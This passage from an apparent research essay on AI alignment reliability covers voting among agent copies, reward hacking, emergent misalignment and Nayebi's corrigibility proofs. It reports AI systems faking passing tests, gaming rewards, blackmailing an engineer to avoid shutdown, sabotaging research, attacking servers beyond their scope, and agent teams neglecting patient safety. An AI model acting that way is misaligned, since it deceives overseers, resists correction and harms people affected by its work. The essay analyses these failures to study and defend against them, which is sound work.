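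*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed that this can work in practice. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate agent and sampled answers until one had enough votes. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially until none was left, and every move was correct.

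The method succeeded even with a simple rule under which the first answer to get three votes won. If there is only one possible wrong answer, this rule gives the same result as a majority of five. Each vote could then be wrong up to about 0.4% of the time, and the method would still have an even chance of getting a million moves right. The model therefore had to be very accurate on single moves, but its error rate could be far higher than one in a million.

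The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because each move has one right answer and a program can easily check whether two answers match. There might be dozens of good ways to write a function, so five copies of a coding agent could each write a different correct version. The copies can still vote on narrower questions, such as whether a command would delete customer records.

The puzzle also comes divided into steps, whereas in a real project somebody has to choose the subtasks. A mistake in that plan can make every later vote irrelevant, because the copies would correctly carry out steps that should not have been in the plan.

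### Flaws that every copy shares

Voting removes only the errors on which the copies differ. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, a misleading file name leads every copy to make the same mistake. The vote would pick that mistake however many copies voted, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps could not exceed about 90%, and failure over a million steps would be almost certain.

A mild form of this appeared in MAKER, where a few moves took noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest. MAKER reduced the problem with "red-flagging", which discarded answers before the vote if they showed signs of a mistake.

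Copies of a model share many failures on METR's tasks too. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even a perfect method of choosing among its attempts would therefore raise its success rate only to about two-thirds. As Zhao reports, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

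Shared flaws are an even greater concern for alignment, because all copies of a model have the same training. If training rewarded the agent for replacing tests with a file that always reports success, each copy may vote to do the same. The vote would be unanimous, and to a developer it would look the same as one for an honest repair. Using different models might help, but they may have learned from similar text and ratings. The independently written programs that Littlewood and Strigini describe also failed together more often than expected by chance.

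As with an agent and its backups, evaluators therefore cannot establish a very low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separate copies. By the rule of three, directly checking that a vote among five copies is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps would take about 300,000 steps without an error. This is feasible if a program can check each step, but not if people have to judge each one.

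### Why teams of agents check less

Companies often divide a long task among agents with different jobs instead of having them vote on each step. Even if every agent does its own part correctly, the finished product can have a fault that no agent was assigned to find. The compounding formula omits such faults because it assumes that the whole task succeeds whenever every step does.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures by giving the same software tasks to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions said that missing a case would be fatal, and called for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost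 of no more than $1,000 per patient.

The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost per patient to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

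Teams of Claude Mythos Preview missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single copy did, a detection rate 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

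Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Some treated the problem as outside their assigned part. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across the models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours statistically explain.

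| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably. Having agents review each other's code did not work reliably, even when the reviewers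 were instructed to look for safety problems.

The explanation is plausible, but the 84% does not prove it. Another Claude model recorded what the agents did from their transcripts, and it had access to each program's score, which could have influenced its judgements. A team that cared more about patients for some other reason would also have tested and fixed more. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. The results for the safety lead are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team's instructions and the outcome improved.

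All the models were Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. The remedies also aim only to make a team as safe as one agent working alone. The safety lead runs on the same model as the coders, so it can deal with a problem that the coders all noticed and left to someone else, but it will probably miss one that the model does not recognise.

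## Whether alignment carries over to new tasks and situations

A company cannot train its agent on every project it will meet, so it trains the agent on a sample and relies on the lessons carrying over to the rest. How well they carry over determines how far Nayebi's worst-case bounds apply to real systems. The bounds grow with the number of objectives, M, because in the hardest tasks, learning about one objective gives no information about the next. The number of states, D, matters most when people have to deal with each state separately.

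If an agent that learns to ask before deleting a customer's invoices also asks before deleting a patient's X-rays, developers don't need to teach it both. Suppose the agent groups the 10¹² states of the billing task into 1,000 kinds and applies what it learns about one state to every state of that kind. Developers then need to teach it 1,000 things instead of 10¹². But the agent's grouping may differ from the one its developers intend. If it groups deletions by the command it uses and ignores whether anyone can undo them, it will also apply the wrong lessons to whole kinds of states.

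### How optimisation takes a system away from its training data

Distribution shift can come from the outside world, as when the company tests its agent on small shops and sells it to a hospital. Training can also cause it. Developers often train a reward model on a sample of rated answers and then train the AI system to score well on that reward model. As the system's score rises, its answers become less like the ones people rated. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the reward model learns from one policy's answers and then has to score those of another.

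Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still produce a system with high regret, meaning that the true value of the system's behaviour falls far short of the best achievable value.

The earlier example of a file that always reports a passing test shows how this happens. Suppose one rated repair in 1,000 is a fake that uses such a file. The reward model gives these fakes a score of 1, although their true value is 0. It scores every other repair correctly, at 0.9 or less, so its average error on the rated sample is only 0.001. Now suppose the agent drafts several repairs and submits the one with the highest learned reward.

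| Repairs drafted | Chance that the agent submits a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching changes.

We can also calculate how accurate the reward model has to be. The trained system does at least as well on the learned reward as the best possible system does. It can therefore be worse in reality only if the reward model underrates the best system or overrates the trained one. Let e be the average error on the rated sample, and let C be the largest factor by which either system takes any action more often than the sample does. For single decisions,

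regret ≤ 2 × C × e.

In the example, C is 1,000 because the fully trained agent always submits a fake. The bound on regret is then 2, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, developers would need an average error below one in 20,000. If the fakes made up one in a million of the rated repairs, developers would need an average error below one in 20 million for the same guarantee.

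Developers cannot solve this for every fault by choosing a better sample. If there are more than 1,000 ways to misbehave that have no actions in common, at least one of them will make up less than 0.1% of any sample. A reward model could be completely wrong about that one and still have an average error below 0.001. A task with a large state space has far more than 1,000 ways to misbehave, so a low average error doesn't guarantee that the reward model is right about all of them.

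The theorem describes what a reward model with a given error could do. A real reward model might score the fakes correctly without having seen any, because it had learned from other examples that cheating is bad. That again depends on whether what it learned carries over to new cases.

### Reward models in practice

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked this divergence while training a model for legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded surface features of the answers, and over about 15,000 reward calculations it rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, and changes in the two were almost uncorrelated. This is an extreme case, since the proxy measured features that had little to do with good legal reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a reward model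 gives higher scores to long answers and the trained system pads its answers until they become less useful.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues that developers should judge a reward model by the true value of the system it produces, since accurate predictions on the original data are not enough. One remedy is to update the reward model as the system changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* does this by retraining on the original ratings, with more weight on answers that the current system is likely to give. This improved results on summarising and chat. However, reweighting cannot supply ratings for kinds of answer missing from the original ratings.

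Developers can also collect new ratings where they expect errors to do the most harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of reliable labels to repair the proxy before optimising it. It reports that earlier work located the harm among high-scoring answers that the original model rarely gives. In the example, developers who checked the 100 highest-scoring repairs out of 100,000 would see only fakes, while 100 repairs chosen at random would probably include none. Checking the highest-scoring repairs therefore makes the problem much more manageable, provided the checkers can recognise a fake.

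### A wrong goal that fits the training data

Even with a perfect reward, a system may learn the wrong goal. Suppose the company wants working software, but the agent learns to aim for passing tests. In training, the two goals conflict in only one project in 10,000, so pursuing the wrong one lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001. If training stops once the agent is within 0.001 of the best possible average, the agent may end up with either goal. If the company then sells the agent to a hospital where half the projects have out-of-date tests, the agent may fail on all of those projects.

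*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high average permits this failure and that training for minimax regret avoids it. Under minimax regret, developers minimise the agent's expected regret in the situations where it is largest. The one project in 10,000 then gets full weight despite being rare, because an agent with the wrong goal does worst there.

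This is a guarantee against one kind of distribution shift, but it leaves much of the difficulty to the developers, who must be able to generate situations that distinguish the two goals and know how well an agent could have done in each. Both are feasible in a simulated maze. This is harder for a coding agent, because developers would first have to think of situations such as a hospital with outdated tests.

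### Training that improved behaviour elsewhere

Anthropic has some of the most detailed evidence that good behaviour can carry over. In its earlier tests, which used fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 did so mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included almost no tasks in which the model used tools.

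They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Data, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
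| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most for whether alignment carries over to new situations. In that data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

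Training on test-like cases therefore does some harm even when it works, because the developer loses a test that used to reveal a wider problem, and the problem remains. For example, if a company trained its agent on cases where backups were missing, wrongful deletions could disappear from its tests even though the agent was no more careful about anything else.

Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

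These results are strong evidence against the assumption, used in the proof of Proposition 1, that every objective is independent. But how well alignment carried over depended on details that would have been hard to predict. Claude produced the advice data by writing answers and then rewriting them to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour fell only to 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from that step.

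### Training that did not carry over

OpenAI tried a related method, with much less encouraging results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems misbehave, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

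On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two usually behaved about equally well. On agentic tasks, all three scored about the same on average. The documents contained about 340 million tokens, over 100 times as many as Anthropic's advice data, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The two experiments also used different models, documents and later training, and nobody has yet shown which of these mattered.

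Lindsey (2026) was similarly cautious about Anthropic's own experience. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports both successes and failures. Together, they suggest that alignment can carry over to new situations, but that developers cannot assume it will.

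Known problems may be easier to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced human researchers. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, and Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

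### When later training rewards the opposite

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the training that made Claude less likely to blackmail would also stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a similar case. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks whose rewards it could hack.

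The original gpt-oss-20b hacked 3% of a set of impossible programming problems before training on the coding tasks and 38% afterwards. The models with the constitution learned to hack too. Khursheed and colleagues also mixed questions about the constitution into the coding training, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed it, but this did not reduce hacking. The models learned to give the right answers in conversation, but this did not carry over to their work as coding agents.

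The reward overrode the rule where the two conflicted, but the earlier training still had some effect on other tasks. On short writing tasks unlike the coding environments, the models with the constitution hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training.

The conflict also changed how the models reasoned. In a second experiment, which rewarded answers to some harmful requests, the models with the constitution argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. A developer who reads the reasoning could notice this, but in one of the coding tests, automated monitors caught fewer of these models' hacks than of the original model's.

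Unlike Kutasov and colleagues, Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference. Their test of this was quite weak, because the reason they gave was that following the rules served American interests, which is very different from explaining why deception harms people. They also trained only one model for each version of the constitution and deliberately made every coding environment hackable. A developer with a few faulty environments among thousands might see a much smaller effect.

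### Narrow faults with broad effects

Bad behaviour can carry over further than good behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in many other areas (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to earn money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also had this effect.

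They propose that the model has learned many characters from its training text, and that bad advice in one area strengthens the malicious ones. They looked for features, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One of these, a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It traces such features to web pages about villains and domination.

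The effect also occurs in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families it tested, including Qwen3.5. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues emphasise in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that alignment drops much more on some questions than on others.

If one feature can change a model's behaviour on health, law and crime together, then training may have to get far fewer than M separate things right. A company would then see far fewer incidents, but each would be much worse. In the earlier example, 100 independent objectives with a 1% failure rate each gave a 63% chance of at least one failure. If all 100 depended on the same feature, the chance of any failure would be only 1%, but all 100 would fail at once.

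Misalignment caused by training can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training it instead on the same amount of good health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, so the correction also carried over from one subject to another. They caution that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

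### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on bad advice is artificial, but developers may accidentally reward a model for hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced this in an open environment, with four or five training runs per condition.

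It also confirmed that inoculation prompting works. In this method, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model may still learn to hack, but it is less likely to learn that it is a system that breaks rules. Giving the model the same message through documents before training did not work, although tests suggested that the model treated the message as true. Making the environments harder to hack did reduce misalignment, without teaching the model to cheat.

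How much learning to hack tasks changes a model's other behavior seems to depend on the setting. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Khursheed and colleagues saw almost no broad malice in their hacking models. A company whose agent learns to fake tests therefore has good reason to check whether the agent also misreports its work, though it should not expect the agent to start giving malicious advice in general.

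### Agents in unfamiliar situations

Finished models still vary widely in how often they misbehave in tests. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios where an agent could gain something by misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 54.6% of the time in scenarios with both a threat to the agent and an opportunity to act on it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice and avoid risks while working. It took unsafe actions in 16.9% of cases, the best result of any model. The two tests count different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone who had seen only the first result would have expected a much better second one.

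In *AURA-Eval*, all 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user asked and the agent should have stopped or objected. Leading models acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of these cases, compared with 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where a safe way existed. The models seem to have learned to choose safe methods more reliably than they have learned to leave a task undone.

Small changes to a situation can affect a model's behavior as much as new tasks can. In *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models took no unsafe actions in 100 scenarios, but after a one-sentence change to the instructions, they took unsafe actions in at least 91% of the scenarios.

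All these scenarios are constructed, and ordinary work contains fewer temptations, but real incidents show a similar weakness. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though their reasoning identified the attack as out of scope. In another, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Both models had the relevant rule, but the first disregarded it and the second treated its situation as an exception, so teaching the rule again would probably not have helped.

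### Average behaviour and rare cases

In the best result from *Teaching Claude Why*, misbehaviour on test dilemmas fell from 22% to about 1%. If a coding agent is acceptable only when it wrongly deletes records at most once in a million tasks, its failure rate must be 10,000 times lower than that. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the same dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety in all situations, and that they cannot rule out harmful actions that their tests would miss.

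Running the same tests more often would not remove this doubt, because confidence that good behavior carries over depends on how many different situations are tested. If an agent behaves perfectly in all 35 scenarios of a benchmark, and those scenarios are a random sample of the kinds of situation it will meet, we can be 95% confident only that it behaves badly in fewer than about 8% of those kinds, however often each scenario is repeated. With three scenarios, the limit is 63%. Getting it below one kind in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different kinds. Researchers also choose their scenarios deliberately, from dangers they have already thought of, so even these limits are too low for dangers they haven't thought of.

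If the exceptions follow simple rules, they may be easier to deal with than their number suggests. Claude 4 misbehaved mainly when it was acting with tools, and Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. *AURA-Eval* found another weakness that is easy to describe, which appears when no safe method exists. Even if a pattern like this covers billions of states, developers may be able to correct it with one change to the training data. But researchers found these patterns only because the failures were common. An exception that affects one task in a million could follow an equally simple rule, and people might not have seen enough cases to recognise it.

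Looking inside the model may give earlier warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, while the model still gave no misaligned answers on their test. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples reached 25% to 75% of the data, depending on the subject. The feature was useful because researchers already knew which kind of misbehaviour to look for. Lindsey expects developers to need such methods more because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

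ARC's work on estimating unobserved failures also depends on looking inside the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires during training, use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to fail less often. The plan would still need a description of the situations the model will face, and Winer lists general methods for making such estimates among its requirements.

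## Narrower goals that may be easier to guarantee

Developers who cannot guarantee everything an agent does may still be able to guarantee part of it. A company could tolerate an agent whose repairs sometimes fail if the agent always stops when a developer tells it to, or never destroys the only copy of a record. Several proposals aim for such limited guarantees. Each avoids part of the difficulty that Nayebi's lower bounds describe, but adds an assumption that may fail in practice.

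### Five objectives in a fixed order

Corrigibility is Nayebi's main example of a short list of objectives. Soares and colleagues gave five criteria for it in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing its off switch, does not try to get the switch pressed, creates only agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise does its job. People who disagree about ethics could still agree on these criteria.

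*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer that makes an agent corrigible and proves that the layer works in "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives proofs of corrigibility for agents that see only part of their situation and learn their objectives imperfectly.

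Nayebi's proofs use a game with one person and one AI agent. In each round the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act without waiting, or shut itself down. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent multiplies each of five scores by a weight and adds up the results. The table gives one example of weights that meet Nayebi's conditions for a single round, if the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.1.

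| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 80 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, otherwise as low as −1 | 60 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 41 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action leaves a list of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 40 |
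| Task | between −1 and +1 | 1 |

These weights keep the objectives in order of priority. A lie loses the agent 82 points and could gain it at most 42 elsewhere, while acting without approval loses it 160 and could gain it at most 124. Nayebi proves that the agent's best strategy in a single round is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid side effects, and do the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds whatever the person knows, and even if she sometimes answers irrationally.

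### Why a single reward fails

Developers who use RLHF usually combine everything they want into one learned score. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five criteria in every environment of a certain kind. For example, an agent that earns a point for each repair would lose all its future points if it were switched off, so it does better by staying on. If it can also replace its reward with a larger number, it does better still by doing that.

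This is a weaker argument for separate objectives than it seems, because the weighted total is also a single number. The total avoids the problem partly because it rewards the agent for waiting, and partly because the game has no action that overwrites the total with something larger. If the game had such an action, a sufficiently patient agent would use it. The published version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for changing the objectives, but the agent would incur that penalty only once.

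Separate objectives still have a practical advantage. Developers can measure each one and set the weights themselves, rather than leaving the tradeoff between honesty and finishing a repair to the training process.

The design reduces M, the number of objectives, to five. But the low-impact score depends on a list of other goals, and that list can grow. When a reader asked where the design forbids killing everyone, Nayebi answered that this could be added to the list. A company would similarly have to add the goal of keeping its records recoverable. If the list has to include everything people would hate to lose, the design again includes most of the objectives that corrigibility was meant to leave out.

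### How failure grows with learning error

A real agent would have to learn to estimate most of these scores. Suppose its estimate of the total is never wrong by more than e points. If it maximises that estimate perfectly, it falls short of the best true total by at most 2e, because it may overrate its own choice by e and underrate the best one by e. With the weights in the table, acting without approval loses at least 36 points after counting everything it could gain. A lie loses at least 40 and a side effect at least 2. The chance of any failure in one round is therefore at most

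2e × (1/36 + 1/40 + 1/2) ≈ 1.1e.

To keep this below 1%, the error must stay below about 0.009 points, on a total that can vary by more than 340 points. Nayebi's formula gives a limit three times as high for this agent, but that limit also grows in proportion to the error.

The error limit has to hold in every possible history. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the proofs use the largest error anywhere. If an agent judged side effects almost perfectly in ordinary projects but was badly wrong about one unusual project, the theorem would guarantee nothing. So a large state space (D) is still a problem, because the estimates have to be accurate throughout it.

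Theorem 3 extends the result to a task with T steps. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much, and so on. The theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect. The limit is still proportional to the error, but it also contains the factor

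1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

This factor is very large because γ has to be small. A patient agent might accept a penalty now in return for more reward later. A side effect lowers the total by at most the low-impact weight, but the three weights above it are larger, so each later step can change the total by more than eight times that weight. The theorem's conditions can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3, but this ignores that when the low-impact weight is raised, the three above it must rise too. Even with γ at 1/9, the factor for ten steps is about 436 million.

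Developers who want an agent to plan ahead usually set the discount factor γ close to 1. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to extend the guarantee to more patient agents, but clipping limits the penalty for a failure as well as the later rewards, so it cannot help once γ reaches 1/2.

The theorem's other guarantees are very weak. It gives an upper bound on the chance that people gradually lose control of an agent that has not otherwise failed, but over 100 steps that bound is at least 99.5%. It also guarantees that people end up better off than if they had shut the agent down at the start, but only if the task's expected value always equals the highest value it can have, and even then the guarantee allows no error.

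### Ranked goals and one-step tests

One reader of Nayebi's work objected that an agent with strictly ranked goals will in practice pursue only the first. It considers the second only when its options tie on the first, and long-term predictions almost never tie exactly. Suppose restarting a server raises the chance that the off switch works next month from 99.99990% to 99.99991%. The agent would restart the server for that reason, without considering the repair. It would consider its lower goals only if it were certain how its actions affected the higher ones.

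Nayebi replied that the four safety goals are one-step tests. The agent meets the first by waiting, whatever happens later. It measures side effects by comparing the next state with the one that would have followed if it had done nothing. Only the task involves looking further ahead, and it comes last. The reader agreed that this works in the mathematics, but thought it would still be challenging to build a real AI system that is suitably short-sighted about its safety goals.

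The reply describes a better design than the one in Theorem 3, where the agent maximises a discounted sum that includes its later safety scores. If the agent applied the tests again at each step, its chance of failing in T steps would be at most T times its chance of failing in one, by the union bound. This would hold for any discount factor γ, as long as the safety weights were large enough to outweigh the value of the whole task. For 1,000 steps, the error would have to be 1,000 times smaller than for one step, which is demanding but far better than a factor of 436 million for ten steps.

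One-step tests can miss effects that build up slowly. Nayebi suggests that the agent could ignore side effects below a set threshold. If the threshold were 0.01, a hundred steps could each lower the chance of recovering the records by 0.009, reducing it from 0.95 to 0.05 without any penalty.

### What corrigibility asks of people

A corrigible agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, every action the agent proposes is worse than switching it off, and the person approves them all. Nayebi therefore assumes a vigilant person, who switches the agent off whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping, given her evidence.

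Her evidence comes partly from the agent, which could truthfully report that all the tests pass without mentioning that someone has replaced them with a file that always reports a pass. The truthfulness score covers only what the agent says. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block statements that are true but misleading. This works only if the damage they cause affects a goal on the list.

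She also has to approve every action. If each of ten million daily tasks needed one ten-second approval, the company would need nearly 3,500 people approving actions for eight hours a day. A single 1,000-step repair could need 1,000 approvals. The proofs are therefore most relevant to agents that take a few important actions, or to designs in which only some actions need approval.

### Checks for all time and checks over short horizons

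Nayebi also proves a limit on checking agents after an attacker has changed their objectives. No program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops. A program that could check every agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

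The result rules out a checker that works for all agents, but engineers can still prove that a particular agent is safe, just as they can prove that many particular programs stop. For example, a short program that blocks every delete command is easy to check because its designers kept it simple. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict their agents this much, and so turns to statistical evidence and ways of detecting and responding to failures.

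Nayebi recommends repeated short-horizon audits, each examining only the next H steps. If H is 1,000, for example, simulating those steps takes a predictable amount of computing, so the auditor always gets an answer. The audit can also add random noise to its results to protect users' data.

Nayebi claims more for these audits than the proof supports. According to Proposition 5 of the corrigibility paper, the audits can efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. But the test in the proof estimates how often the agent violates corrigibility, and the agent passes if the estimate is below 25%. An agent that wrongly deleted records in one run out of ten would usually pass.

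A better test is unlikely to solve this in general. An agent could make a random guess at a hard puzzle and misbehave only if the guess was right. An auditor could only decide whether its chance of misbehaving was exactly zero by finding out whether the puzzle had a solution. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this for every such puzzle.

Short audits are still feasible as ordinary tests, but they have the same limits. By the rule of three, showing that violations occur in fewer than one in a million 1,000-step runs takes three million clean runs, or three billion steps. An agent that behaves well for 1,000 steps may misbehave on the next one, so the auditor has to repeat the audit from the state the agent has reached. The small chances of failure that each audit leaves open add up.

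### Concentrating on the worst states

Another proposal is to set strict standards only where a failure would do the most damage, rather than try to cover every state. Nayebi recommends this for reward hacking and for learning the five corrigibility scores. The company could require a failure rate of one in a million for actions that might destroy records, and accept one in a hundred for badly worded comments in the code.

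This reduces D but leaves it large. The billing task has forty yes-or-no features. If developers consider only projects with no backup and with access to the live database, the other 38 can still vary, which leaves about 270 billion states. The main benefit is that dangerous cases become common enough to sample, and ε and δ need to be small only for these cases. M also falls if the company sets no standard for less important objectives.

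The new assumption is that somebody has identified the right states. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss once in 10,000 tasks, and the company's list of states covers 99% of those losses. If the company prevents every loss on its list, one task in a million still ends in a serious loss. Reaching one in a billion would require a list that covers 99.999% of them. Once all the remaining losses come from states missing from the list, more testing of the listed states won't reduce them.

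Developers can start a list of dangerous states with past accidents and hazards they can imagine, but this will miss new kinds of failure. They can also use an AI system to search for dangerous states. The system may find many that people would miss, but a model that fails to detect a hazard while working may also fail to detect it while searching.

The choice also depends on whose losses count. A shop might list lost sales first, while its customers care more about a leaked address. A hospital would include a missing X-ray. If they all must agree on the list, the number of agents, N, becomes a difficulty again, although they may agree more easily about the worst outcomes than about everything else.

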